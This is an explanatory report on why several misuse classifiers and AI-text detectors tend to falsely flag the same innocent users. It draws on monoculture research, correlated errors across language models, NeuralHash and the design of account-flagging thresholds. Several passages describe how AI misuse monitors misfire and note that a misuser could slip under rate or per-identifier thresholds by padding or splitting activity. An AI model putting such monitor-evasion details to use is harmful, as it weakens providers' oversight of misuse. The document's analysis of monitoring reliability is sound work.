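*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) studies "algorithmic monoculture", in which many organisations rely on the same or similar software. Its example is a job applicant whom every employer's screening software rejects. To measure the overlap, the paper divides the share of people whom all the systems fail by the share expected if the systems failed independently, which is the product of their failure rates. A ratio of 1 means no more overlap than chance. For two of the invented service's classifiers with a correlation of 0.05, the ratio is about 6.

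*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) compares products that companies such as Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM sold between 2020 and 2022. For each of 11 datasets, it reports how often three competing products all got the same item wrong. The ratios below are calculated from its published error rates for five of the datasets.

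| Task and dataset | Error rates of the three products | All three wrong, if independent | All three wrong, observed | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment of text (IMDB) | 14%, 22%, 48% | 1.4% | 4.3% | 3 |
| Emotion in faces (FER+) | 16%, 32%, 32% | 1.6% | 6.6% | 4 |
| Sentiment of text (WAIMAI) | 11%, 15%, 18% | 0.3% | 6.5% | 22 |
| Sentiment of text (SHOP) | 8%, 10%, 12% | 0.09% | 3.9% | 43 |
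| Spoken commands (AMNIST) | 1.5%, 1.5%, 4.3% | 0.001% | 0.2% | about 200 |

The ratio is well above 1 in all 11 datasets. It tends to be highest where errors are rarest, partly because rarer errors allow a larger ratio. If three products have the same error rate and always fail on the same items, the ratio is 1 divided by the square of that rate, which is about 11 at a 30% error rate and 10,000 at 1%. In the last row, if errors were independent, all three products would be expected to fail together on about 0.3 recordings out of 30,000, but they did so on about 60.

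Misuse classifiers with a 1% false-positive rate are closest to that last row, but the comparison is loose because these figures count every kind of error and the three products all did the same job. Bommasani and colleagues studied something closer to different classifiers judging one account. They trained separate models on US census records to predict whether a person had a job, how their income compared with the poverty line and whether they had health insurance. Mistakes on all three tasks fell on the same individuals more often than chance predicts. When the researchers repeated the calculation with the average error rates of racial groups instead of individuals, the ratio was close to 1. A company that compared false flags only across a few obvious groups of customers could therefore miss individuals whom its classifiers repeatedly misjudge.

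Toups and colleagues found that improving one product seldom helped the people whom all the products failed. Both competitors also failed on 27% of the items that an improved product had originally got wrong, but only 10% of its improvements were on such items. When Amazon's sentiment tool improved on the WAIMAI dataset, it corrected 303 mistakes, none of them on text that both competitors had misread. If misuse classifiers behave the same way, the easiest misfires to fix would be isolated ones, which don't cause false flags under a rule requiring four firings. Halving each classifier's false-positive rate would then reduce false flags by much less than the factor of 16 expected if their errors were independent.

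### Nine models, seven families

Separately built systems can make very similar mistakes. Kohli's panel of nine models came from seven families, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, but was equivalent to only about 2.2 independent models. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 human annotators. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. All nine models got 51 of the pairs wrong, about 1,300 times as many as their separate error rates would predict if the errors were independent.

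Choosing models from different companies barely lowered the correlation, which was about 0.44 for two models from the same company and 0.39 for models from different ones. The most similar pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering raised the average correlation to 0.46.

Some questions are hard for everyone, but most of the overlap in the models' errors had some other cause. Kohli sorted the sentence pairs into three levels of difficulty, based on how much the human annotators disagreed, then shuffled each model's errors within each level. This keeps the overlap that comes from difficulty and removes the rest, and the average correlation fell to 0.06. Human disagreement is an imperfect measure of difficulty, since a sentence can be easy for people and hard for every model. But even a correlation of 0.06 would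 be too high for the invented service's 5-of-20 rule.

Kohli's figures may not apply to misuse classifiers. The models were wrong on 28% to 36% of the sentence pairs, whereas each classifier in the invented service misfires on 1% of innocent accounts. The models also all did the same task, while misuse classifiers may look for different things. The high error rate is probably the less serious problem. When Kohli repeated the test on a task where models choose the better of two answers, the panel's majority was right 93% of the time, and the correlation was still 0.44.

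If two classifiers each had a 1% false-positive rate and a correlation of 0.39, an innocent account that set off one would have about a 40% chance of setting off the other. The invented service's rule fails at about an eighth of that correlation, so misuse classifiers would still overlap too much for the rule to work even if their correlation were several times lower than Kohli's figure.

### What the classifiers have in common

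False flags overlap most when the "different" classifiers are all one model. In a simulated prediction market, *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.68 between separate runs of the same model, so ten runs are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. A company that builds its classifiers by giving one model 20 policies to check could have a similar problem. The policies should make the verdicts somewhat less correlated, but if the model misreads a user's purpose, the error could affect all of them.

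However, a shared base model does not always make classifiers' errors overlap more. Bommasani and colleagues trained image classifiers to spot earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities, either from scratch or by adapting a general image model called CLIP. The classifiers trained from scratch failed on more of the same people than those built on CLIP, the opposite of what the researchers expected. They suggest that classifiers trained only on the celebrity photographs picked up the quirks of that collection, while CLIP's much broader training protected against this.

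Their evidence on shared training data is more consistent. They trained models for different tasks either on the same people's records or on records of different people from the same source. Using the same records usually produced more overlap. The models' error rates were nearly identical in both cases, so comparing accuracy alone would have missed the difference.

Labelling rules could have the same effect. Suppose a company tells its annotators to mark all working attack code as harmful, regardless of who asked for it. Every classifier trained on those labels will tend to flag defensive research, even if they use different base models and different examples.

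Classifiers can also react to the same words. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested several on harmless prompts containing words that often appear in attacks on AI models. IBM's Granite classifier misfired on 2 of 113 prompts with one such word and on 12 of 113 with three. Qwen3Guard went from 0 to 4, and Llama Guard 4 from 0 to 3. These three classifiers, each from a different company, all misfired more often when prompts had more of these words, though the counts are small and don't show whether they misfired on the same prompts. Two others, LLaDA-Guard and ShieldGemma, never misfired.

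*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, October 2026) suggests that monitors also respond to how harmful a whole conversation sounds. The researchers started with conversations in which an AI agent carries out a harmful task, then wrote versions in which the agent refuses at the point where it would first have done something harmful. A monitor that judges what the agent does should let these versions pass. The monitors were set to flag at most 10% of benign conversations, but even those instructed to judge the agent's actions flagged 28% to 48% of the refusals when running on most of the ten models tested. Another type of monitor, which judged the whole conversation, gave the refusal message itself a suspicion score of 8 or more out of 10 on all but one model.

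The users in these conversations had asked for something harmful, so a company judging accounts might be right to count many of these flags. The result is more worrying for innocent users whose conversations sound like these, such as a content moderator who pastes in a death threat and asks whether it breaks the rules. One model wrote all the conversations and simulated the agent's tools, so the exact percentages may not hold for real traffic.

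### One innocent reason, many firings

Even if the company solved all these problems and its 20 classifiers had nothing in common, some innocent users would still set off far more of them than others, because their work gives them one innocent reason to make many suspicious requests. A novelist writing a thriller may ask about poisons, forged passports and disabling an alarm. A biologist may ask how a virus spreads, how to grow it and which drugs it resists. A moderator has to read threats, scams and hate speech, and a security tester has to do what an attacker would do, with the owner's permission.

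In the invented service, suppose that 1% of innocent accounts, or 99,990 people, belong to such users, and that each classifier has a 20% chance of misfiring on them. To keep the average at 1%, each classifier must misfire on about 0.81% of the other innocent accounts. Within each group, the classifiers are fully independent. The share of innocent accounts that a k-of-20 rule flags is then

0.01 × T(20%) + 0.99 × T(0.81%)

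where T is the binomial tail at the given false-positive rate. For k = 5, T is 37% for the prone group and about 1 in 2 million for everyone else.

| Firings required (k) | Ordinary innocent accounts flagged | Prone innocent accounts flagged | Prone group's share of false flags |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,483,000 | 98,800 | 6% |
| 2 | 111,500 | 93,100 | 46% |
| 3 | 5,370 | 79,400 | 94% |
| 4 | 184 | 58,800 | 99.7% |
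| 5 | 5 | 37,000 | 99.99% |

The 5-of-20 rule catches 762 misusers but also flags about 37,000 innocent people, so its precision is about 2%. All but about five of those innocent people come from the prone group. Siblings probably account for the strongest matches in Arizona's DNA database in the same way.

Each classifier has a 20% chance of firing on a prone user and a 30% chance of firing on a misuser, but there are 100 times as many prone users. Raising the threshold increases the share of flags that are correct, but too slowly to help. A 10-of-20 rule would still flag about 260 prone users while catching only 48 misusers. Most flags would be correct only if k were at least 14, and the company should then expect to catch less than one misuser.

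Whether these classifiers count as independent depends on which accounts are included. Their correlation is zero within either group but about 0.037 across all innocent accounts, because some accounts are more prone to false flags than others. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes a similar point about claims that AI models agree "too much". The amount of excess agreement depends on how the researcher defines independence and on which models and items are included. For false flags, the relevant population is all innocent accounts, since the company doesn't know in advance which ones are prone.

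A much smaller group of about 2,000 such accounts, or 1 in 5,000, would be enough for the 5-of-20 rule to flag as many innocent people as misusers. The correlation between any two classifiers would then be below 0.001, so they would look independent. About 1,070 innocent accounts would set off both, compared with the 1,000 expected if the classifiers were independent. The 20% rate is invented, and no AI company has published figures showing how large such a group is.

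### Essays by people writing in a second language

The best-documented group of this kind comes from outside misuse monitoring. Schools and universities use AI-text detectors, which try to tell whether a person or a machine wrote something. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul et al., 2023) tested seven of them on two sets of human-written essays. One set was 91 essays for the TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers, taken from a Chinese education forum. The other was 88 essays by American 13- and 14-year-olds. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays as machine-written, and about 5% of the American ones.

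All seven detectors flagged the same 18 of the 91 TOEFL essays. If their errors were independent, the expected number would be about 2.9 (0.6122⁷ × 91), or fewer if their error rates differed. The overlap was therefore at least six times what independence would predict. Two essays passed all seven detectors, compared with at most 0.12 expected under independence.

The figures also allow a rough split between overlap due to the type of writer and overlap that remains among similar writers. An investigator who mixed the two sets of essays without knowing who had written in a second language would find an average false-positive rate of about 34% and expect at most 0.09 of the 179 essays to get all seven flags. Treating the detectors as equally error-prone, knowing the writers' background raises the expected number about 33-fold, from 0.09 to 2.9. The remaining factor of six is overlap within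 the TOEFL essays. In this case, a company that knew which users were prone to false flags would have explained most of the overlap but still underestimated it.

The likely reason is that many of these detectors relied on perplexity, a measure of how hard a text's words are for a language model to predict. Machine-written text tends to be predictable, and so does writing by people with a limited vocabulary. The 18 essays that all seven detectors flagged had lower perplexity than the rest. Liang and colleagues then asked ChatGPT to make the TOEFL essays' word choices sound more like a native speaker's. The average false-positive rate fell from 61% to 12%, and only one essay still got all seven flags. Simplifying the vocabulary of the American essays raised their average rate from 5% to 57%. Most of the detectors also used the same base model, GPT-2, so similarities among the writers and among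 the detectors probably both contributed to the shared false flags.

The study was small, and its detectors are now old. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), the detection company Turnitin replied that its own product showed a significant gap between native and non-native writers only on texts below its recommended minimum of 300 words. (The same paper raises the possibility that detectors misjudge autistic writers too, but the evidence it cites is anecdotal.)

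### Newer detectors

The best current detectors make far fewer mistakes. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran two commercial detectors on applications to an American master's programme, including three years of applications from before ChatGPT was widely available. Each applicant submitted at least five essays and counted as flagged if the detector judged any of them AI-written, in effect a 1-of-n rule. GPTZero flagged 0.8% of the earlier applicants and Pangram flagged 0.3%. For GPTZero, they found no evidence of a higher false-positive rate among international applicants or people who had taken an English-language test.

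The overlap between detectors can also be small. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) used an openly available detector that flagged 1,593 of 20,100 web pages from an early control period, before machine-written pages should have been common. Pangram 4 flagged only two of the same pages, neither of them among the 1,593, so it did not share the other detector's many mistakes. But the lack of overlap is only weak evidence about whether Pangram's own rare mistakes are independent, because even independent detectors would have had no flags in common about 85% of the time.

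Many freely available AI-text detectors still wrongly flag writing by non-native speakers. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 of them on academic manuscripts by such writers. On manuscripts written before ChatGPT, false-positive rates ranged from almost 0% to 100%. Four detectors that rely on simple word statistics each flagged at least 99.8%, and a fifth, based on the RoBERTa model, flagged 93%. A rule requiring any five of the 13 detectors to fire would therefore have flagged at least 92% of these human-written manuscripts, even though four of those five flags would have come from variations on one method.

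Some of the other detectors responded to different features of the text. After professional editors revised the same manuscripts, MAGE's false-positive rate fell from 17% to 8%, while Fast-DetectGPT's rose from 25% to 32%. Detectors whose error rates move in opposite directions are more useful in a count than four that flag everything, because an innocent quirk that sets off one may not set off the other.

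Detectors that make fewer errors on unaided human writing can still flag innocent writers. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of published abstracts that had received only light AI editing, and GPTZero flagged 38% to 49%. The paper considers such editing acceptable and warns that people who use AI to translate their work into English are especially at risk. Under a policy that allows AI editing, two much-improved detectors could therefore still misfire on many of the same people, now because they used an AI tool rather than because of their vocabulary.

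### False flags in security work

AI companies acknowledge that professionals can set off their safeguards. OpenAI warns that its systems may flag legitimate security research, but says they are "still being calibrated" and expects them to affect only a small portion of traffic. Anthropic relaxes its cybersecurity safeguards for vetted professionals through its *Cyber Verification Program*, but tells members that they may still meet refusals and "classifier blocks for allowed security work". The programme doesn't change the safeguards for other subjects, such as biology, so a researcher whose innocent work involves both security and biology could pass the security checks and still set off the biology ones.

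These statements confirm that misfires happen to people in this line of work, but they do not give rates or show how often several classifiers misfire on the same person. "A small portion of traffic" could also include a large share of one profession. In the example with a prone group, the 5-of-20 rule flags 0.4% of all innocent accounts, which a company could fairly call a small portion, but it flags 37% of prone users.

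Individual complaints are weaker evidence, because outsiders usually can't check them and people who broke the rules also complain. In *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a user called tanwe claimed to have lost a ChatGPT account while recruiting security staff. The user reported pasting in résumés to screen candidates for jobs testing companies' defences. The résumés described the candidates' previous work in phrases such as "exploit development" and "attack automation". The user said that OpenAI rejected an appeal with a standard message, and doubted that a person had read the appeal.

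If this account is accurate, the recruiter wasn't doing security work, and one ordinary task produced new suspicious phrases with every candidate. A staff member moved the case to a private support ticket and closed the thread, so it does not show whether OpenAI restored the recruiter's account.

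## Counting over many messages, long sessions and shared accounts

So far, every customer of the invented service has faced the same 20 tests, one from each classifier. Many real rules instead count how often one classifier fires across a person's messages, so n is the number of messages that person sends. A user who sends 30 times as many messages gives the classifier 30 times as many chances to misfire. A threshold that rarely flags occasional users by mistake can therefore falsely flag many busy ones. Misfires also tend to cluster, which can push even an occasional user over the threshold.

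### A light user and a heavy user

Suppose a classifier misfires on 1 innocent message in 1,000, independently each time. A light user sends 100 messages a month and a heavy user sends 3,000, all of them innocent. If the company flags an account at its fifth misfire and never resets the count, an account is flagged after 5,000 messages on average. The heavy user reaches that point in 50 days and the light user in just over four years, but the rule eventually flags both if they remain customers.

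The company could instead reset the count every calendar month, or set the threshold as a rate, such as 1% of the month's messages. The next table gives the chance that each rule flags these innocent users within a year.

| Rule | Light user | Heavy user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five firings, no time limit | 0.8% | practically certain |
| Five firings in one month | 1 in 1.2 million | 91% |
| Firings on 1% of a month's messages | 70% | practically zero |
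| 1% of a month's messages and at least five firings | 1 in 1.2 million | practically zero |

The monthly reset protects the light user almost completely but does little for the heavy user, who averages three misfires a month and so will often have five. Raising the monthly threshold to ten would cut the heavy user's risk of a false flag to about 1.3% a year, but a misuser who sent only 100 messages a month would then be flagged only if at least ten of them set off the classifier.

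A rate has the opposite weakness, because a single misfire puts the light user at 1%. Requiring both a minimum rate and a minimum count protects both users, but it lets a misuser hide by sending a lot of harmless messages. A heavy user can set off the classifier 29 times in a month, almost ten times the innocent average, without reaching 1%.

Volume can also make separate classifiers misfire on the same people. Suppose 20 classifiers each misfire on only 1 message in 100,000, and each counts as fired if it fires at least once in a year. Each then has a 1.2% chance of firing on the light user and a 30% chance on the heavy user. That 30% equals the detection rate for misusers in the invented service. The 5-of-20 rule would flag about 1 in 310,000 light users and 77% of heavy ones. Unlike penetration testers, these heavy users could be writing about any subject.

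### Apple's threshold of 30

The best-documented k-of-n rule for accounts comes from a plan Apple announced in August 2021 to look for known images of child sexual abuse among the photos people upload to iCloud. A program called NeuralHash would turn each photo into a short code, or hash, and the system would compare it with the hashes of known abuse images. In its review of the plan's security, Apple (2021) set the threshold at 30 matching photos. Until an account passed that threshold, encryption would prevent Apple from seeing or even counting the matches.

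The count had no time window. Bhowmick, Boneh and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Apple PSI System* that the server would check periodically, perhaps once a week, but each check would cover everything the customer had uploaded so far. A large enough library of innocent photos would therefore eventually reach any fixed threshold.

Open Privacy's *Obfuscated Apples*, written before Apple published its figures, shows how much a user's volume could affect the risk of a false flag. Apple had promised that an innocent account would have less than a 1 in a trillion chance of being flagged. The paper assumed a threshold of ten and an average user who adds three or four photos a day, and worked backwards from that promise to an error rate of about 1 in 2,900 per photo. At that rate, a new parent taking 50 photos a day, about 14 times as many as the average user, would have a 6% chance of passing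 the threshold within a year.

Apple's published method avoids this problem by setting the threshold for a photo library larger than any customer's. Apple had compared 100 million ordinary photos with the database of abuse images and found three false matches. It assumed a false-match rate about 33 times higher, 1 in a million, and chose a threshold that kept the chance of falsely flagging an account that large below 1 in a trillion. *More on Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning*, a post on the security blog Educated Guesswork, called this procedure fairly reasonable as long as nobody doctors the images. The post noted that readers could calculate the size of the assumed library but did not give the figure.

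A library of 5.8 million photos would produce 5.8 false matches on average. If those matches were independent, the binomial tail puts the chance of 30 or more at about 1 in a trillion. (Read strictly, Apple's rule required a 31st match, which raises the library to about 6.2 million photos.) The parent taking 50 photos a day would need more than 300 years to take 5.8 million. For a library of 50,000 photos, the same calculation gives a chance of 1 in 3 × 10^71, but a figure that extreme is reliable only if the assumption of independence holds.

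### Thirty photos and one mistake

The calculation treats 30 false matches as 30 separate coincidences. But Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) describes NeuralHash's main purpose as ensuring that "identical and visually similar images result in the same hash". If a parent takes a burst of 30 nearly identical photos of a child on a swing, the photos may all share one hash. If that hash happens to match an abuse image's, one mistake would produce all 30 matches.

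The chance of this is about 1 in a million per burst. If 100 million customers each had one such burst, about 100 of them would reach the threshold by accident. The number would be about three at Apple's measured error rate, and almost certainly zero at the promised rate of 1 in a trillion.

Sarah Jamie Lewis, a critic of the plan, raised this problem at the time. In a comment quoted by *NeuralHash Implementation and Collision* (2021), a blog's collection of reactions, she pointed out that Apple removes duplicate photos, but that shots in a burst are different photos of the same subject. Bhowmick and colleagues discuss a related case, in which someone copies a picture from a USB stick onto two devices, and the copies get different identifiers and count twice. Their paper leaves this to a mechanism outside the protocol, which it does not describe. Open Privacy's *A Closer Look at Fuzzy Threshold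 PSI (ftPSI-AD)* presumes that the photo app or operating system would check for duplicates, but such a check might catch exact copies and still miss shots in a burst.

Smaller groups of similar photos also weaken the guarantee. The next table assumes that every photo belongs to a group whose photos share the same code, so one false match counts once for each photo in the group.

| Photos in each group | False matches needed | Risk with 5.8 million photos | Risk with 50,000 photos |
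| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30 | 1 in 1 trillion | practically zero |
| 2 | 15 | 1 in 2.3 million | practically zero |
| 5 | 6 | 1 in 790 | 1 in 730 trillion |
| 10 | 3 | 1 in 47 | 1 in 48 million |
| 30 | 1 | 1 in 6 | 1 in 600 |

Grouping the photos in the enormous library into pairs makes a false flag more than 400,000 times as likely. In an ordinary library, a false flag stays unlikely unless the groups are large. The last row is an extreme case, because nobody's photos all come in groups of 30.

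NeuralHash is worse at recognising similar photos than Apple intended, which weakens the burst argument. In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel identified at least 4,629 pictures in a collection of celebrity faces that should have shared a code with a near-identical picture, but about 65% of them did not. A burst of 30 photos would therefore probably split into several codes, and a burst would have to be longer for one mistake to reach the threshold. But some of these pictures differed in filter or pose, so consecutive frames of one scene may share a code more often.

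The same study casts doubt on using one error rate for all photos. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found no two different images with the same code among 202,599 pictures without people, but 12 such pairs among the same number of celebrity faces. They compared every picture in each set with every other, as in the Arizona DNA count, so 12 pairs is about 1 in 1.7 billion comparisons. At that rate, comparing one face with a database of about 1,700 similar portraits would already carry a 1 in a million risk of a false match.

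Celebrity portraits resemble each other more than family photos do, and Apple's test against the real database found far fewer errors than this would suggest. Still, someone who mostly photographs faces may run a higher risk than someone who photographs landscapes. Open Privacy's *Revisiting First Impressions* had already warned that NeuralHash might not treat all kinds of images the same way.

### Apple's safeguards

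Apple's system had two more checks for accounts that passed the threshold. The server would check low-resolution copies of the matching photos with a second hash, and human reviewers would look at any that matched again. Apple would close the account and report the customer only if the reviewers confirmed the abuse.

If the second hash also erred on 1 photo in a million, and its errors were independent of NeuralHash's, the risk from a burst would fall back to 1 in a trillion. However, Educated Guesswork's *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?* guessed that the two hashes had a similar structure and said that Apple could increase confidence by publishing how often they agreed.

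Human review is the stronger safeguard here. A reviewer can see at a glance that a photo of a child on a swing is not an abuse image, which is easier than judging an ambiguous request about malware. A false flag under Apple's plan would mostly have harmed innocent customers' privacy, because a stranger would have looked at their photos. It would seldom have led to a false accusation.

Apple withdrew the plan after strong criticism over privacy and security, so nobody found out how many innocent accounts would have passed the threshold. According to Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, NeuralHash is still on all Apple devices, and Apple has not disclosed what it does. They add that Apple had reproduced all their results and was looking into solutions.

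### Follow-up questions

Flags can cluster within a conversation. A student who asks how a piece of malware spreads will probably ask several more questions about it. If the classifier reads the earlier messages along with each new one, it may wrongly flag every follow-up. Five flags in one conversation may then all come from a single mistake about what the student is doing.

Suppose the classifier still misfires on 1 innocent message in 1,000 overall, but the misfires are clustered: each conversation has 20 messages, and the classifier misfires on ten of them in 1 innocent conversation out of 500. The light user has five conversations a month and the heavy user has 150. A rule of five firings in one month now has an 11% chance of flagging the light user within a year, compared with 1 in 1.2 million when the misfires were independent. The heavy user's risk rises only from 91% to 97%. Clustering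 therefore raises the risk most for the light user, whom the monthly reset had protected. Adding the 1% condition doesn't help, because ten misfires are 10% of the light user's messages that month.

A company can remove most of this effect by counting each conversation at most once. Requiring five suspicious conversations in a month would reduce the heavy user's risk to about 1 in 5,600 a year and the light user's to almost zero. But misuse confined to one long conversation would also count only once. Some innocent topics also carry over between conversations, such as when a novelist works on the same poisoning scene every evening for a month.

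### Long coding sessions

Programmers now leave AI agents working for hours, and one session can contain more text than several novels. Reflection AI's monitor flags a session if the monitor's score passes the threshold at any one token. In November 2026, Alfano and colleagues reported that it flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions with real users, or about 18 sessions. The longest of the 3,217 sessions ran to 1.02 million tokens.

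That is a low rate for a rule that needs only one firing among so many tokens. Neighbouring tokens are part of the same text, so their misfires should tend to fall in the same sessions, which helps reduce false flags when one firing is enough. Alfano and colleagues also set the threshold by counting flagged sessions instead of flagged passages, because one false alarm can interrupt a whole session. In the harmless sessions of their main test set, the monitor flagged 0.80% of the passages but 5.44% of the sessions.

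A low false-alarm rate per session can still add up over a year. A developer who runs one session each working day, or 250 a year, would average 1.4 false alarms at the 0.56% rate. If false alarms were independent across sessions, a rule that flagged an account after five alarms in a year would flag about 1.4% of such developers. A developer who ran ten sessions a day would almost certainly reach five.

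The kind of work matters as much as the amount. The 5.44% rate comes from the same monitor at the same setting, but on harder material that includes simulated security tasks. At that rate, even the developer with one session a day would almost certainly reach five alarms within a year. A stricter setting flagged about three of the ordinary coding sessions (0.09%), and would cut the risk of reaching five alarms to about 8% for the developer with ten sessions a day. But it would catch fewer misusers, because it detected 80% of the harmful sessions in the main test set, compared with 94% at the looser setting.

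### Many people behind one account

The heaviest "user" may be a company whose customers or staff share one account. For its specialised cybersecurity models, OpenAI asks organisations to send a separate identifier for each end user. If an organisation does so and its traffic exceeds the thresholds for suspicious activity, OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, OpenAI may suspend the whole organisation. An organisation that thinks its seven-day suspension is a mistake and cannot wait for it to end can contact support.

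Suppose an app has 1,000 light users, all innocent, who together send 100,000 messages a month through one shared account. If each message has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of a misfire, the account collects about 100 misfires a month and reaches five in about a day and a half. If identifiers let misfires be counted separately for each user, the chance that any of the 1,000 reaches five in a month is about 1 in 14,000. OpenAI has not explained whether its thresholds rise with an organisation's traffic.

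If the company flags accounts by rate instead, sharing an account can hide a misuser. The shared account would need 1,000 firings in a month to reach 1%, so one person could add hundreds of firings to the usual 100 without triggering a flag.

When monitoring pools an organisation's messages, a flag is correct if at least one user is a misuser. If 1 person in 10,000 is a misuser, an organisation with 1,000 users has about a 10% chance of containing at least one. A flag on the organisation is therefore much more likely to be correct than a flag on one person with the same likelihood ratio. But even when the flag is correct, suspending the organisation cuts off about 999 innocent people along with the misuser.

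Identifiers solve this only if each one stays with the same person. An app that issued a new identifier for every session would spread a misuser's firings across many apparent users, and perhaps none of them would reach the threshold.

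## How a false-flag rate can be measured

The false-flag counts for the invented service all come from a formula and an assumption about how the classifiers' errors overlap. A real company doesn't know the overlap, so it has to measure the false-flag rate, which is the share of innocent accounts that the whole rule flags. It can run the rule on accounts it knows to be innocent, compare its counts of firings with those expected by chance, or have people review a random sample of flagged accounts. Companies also publish figures on appeals, but these are much less informative than they seem.

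### What separate error rates leave out

Even if the company knows that each of its 20 classifiers fires on 1% of innocent accounts, the 5-of-20 rule could produce from zero to 399,960 false flags. Measuring each classifier more precisely would not narrow that range, because it would not show whether the classifiers misfire on the same accounts.

European law mainly requires platforms to report the separate rates. The reporting template in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) requires accuracy, precision and recall for automatically removed content, with separate rows for each type of moderation system, such as each classifier. It has no row for a rule that combines several classifiers to judge an account. Anthropic can run several classifiers at once, each for a specific kind of harm, and also acts against whole accounts, according to the overview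 of its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). Such a company could fill in every row correctly without revealing how often it flags innocent people.

To measure the rule's false-flag rate, the company has to run all the classifiers and the threshold together on whole innocent accounts, then count the flags.

### The rule of three

If the rule flags none of m accounts that the company knows to be innocent, its false-flag rate could still be above zero. If that rate is f, the chance of seeing no flags is (1 − f)ᵐ, which drops to 5% when f is about 3/m. The company can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/m. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a particular complication can rule out only risks above about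 3%.

To support a claim of 1 false flag in a million, a company would need to test about 3 million innocent accounts and get no flags. The invented service needs far fewer accounts if it only wants most of its flags to be correct. The 5-of-20 rule catches 762 misusers, so it must raise fewer than 762 false flags, or about 1 for every 13,100 innocent accounts. A test of 39,400 innocent accounts with no flags would be enough to show that the rate is below this limit. If the classifiers' misfires had a correlation of 0.05, the same test would produce about 98 false flags, and the company could hardly miss the problem.

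Finding 39,400 accounts that are known to be innocent is harder. Employees and volunteers are easy to vet, but they may include few of the penetration testers and novelists who set off many classifiers. Ordinary customers are more representative, but the company can't assume they are innocent. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026), Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its rules brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The share of accounts may be very different, and much of this rule-breaking may be minor. But even in the invented service, where misuse is rare, 39,400 ordinary accounts would include about four misusers, and the rule would flag about three of them, so someone would have to check each flag before counting it as false.

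The 3/m figure is an upper limit, so it is a poor estimate of the actual rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious limits can backfire when people reuse them in later predictions or decisions. If the company treated 1 in 13,100 as the actual rate, it would conclude that half its flags were wrong. It might then require six firings for a flag and miss 179 more misusers, even though the true number of false flags could be as low as 14.

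Multiplying the limits for separate classifiers is worse. If five classifiers each have no misfires in a test on 1,000 innocent accounts, each has an upper limit of 0.3%, and the product of the five limits is about 1 in 4 trillion. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining such limits makes the result even more pessimistic, since all five rates are unlikely to be at their limits at once. But if the five classifiers always misfire on the same accounts, all five could fire together on as many as 0.3% of innocent accounts, which is about 12 billion times the product. The company can't know which error is larger unless it tests the classifiers together.

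### Apple's two tests

Apple tested NeuralHash on 100 million ordinary photos, which produced three false matches, and on about 500,000 pornographic images of adults, which produced none. The second test matters because pornographic images of adults probably look more like abuse images than ordinary photos do. By the rule of three, finding no false matches in a sample of that size is still consistent with a false-match rate of up to 6 in a million, which is six times the rate Apple assumed for its calculations and called conservative.

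The test on ordinary photos is much stronger evidence. It found three false matches in 100 million, so a true rate above about 1 in 13 million is unlikely, at least for similar photos. The weakness of the other test might not have mattered much, even for a collection of adult images. With a false-match rate of 6 in a million and independent errors, a threshold of 30 matches would keep the risk of a false flag below 1 in a trillion for libraries of up to about 970,000 pictures.

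Both tests counted photos, whereas Apple's promise of less than 1 in a trillion was about accounts. No test could confirm that promise directly, because by the rule of three it would need 3 trillion innocent accounts. Apple could only calculate the risk from the error rate per photo, by assuming that false matches do not cluster.

### Comparing the counts with chance

A company can learn a lot about overlap without knowing which accounts are innocent. Like Arizona's DNA laboratory, it can count the accounts with one, two, three or more firings and compare those counts with what would be expected if the signals fired independently.

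Shuffling is a simple way to predict how many accounts will have three firings by coincidence. The company makes a table with a row for each account and a column for each classifier, and marks every firing. It then shuffles each column separately, so each classifier still fires on the same number of accounts, but on random ones. Any accounts that now have three firings have them by coincidence. The company counts these accounts, repeats the shuffle many times and averages the counts.

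This method keeps each classifier's own firing rate, so it avoids Brenner's error of giving all 13 DNA loci the same chance of matching. When Kohli shuffled the errors of nine AI models, none of 10,000 shuffles produced as much correlation as the real answers. Items that very few or very many models got wrong were also more common than independent errors would predict. All nine models were right on 290 of the 1,000 items, while their separate error rates predict about 29 if their errors are independent.

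The next table applies the method to all 10 million accounts in the invented service, including the 1,000 misusers. The third column shows what the company would count if its classifiers misfired independently on innocent accounts, and the last column shows the same counts if those misfires had a correlation of 0.01.

| Exact number of firings | Predicted by shuffling | Counted, independent misfires | Counted, correlation of 0.01 |
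| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,656,200 | 1,652,200 | 1,407,800 |
| 2 | 159,400 | 158,600 | 229,400 |
| 3 | 9,690 | 9,680 | 35,900 |
| 4 | 417 | 543 | 5,450 |
| 5 | 14 | 192 | 931 |
| 6 or more | 0.35 | 584 | 699 |

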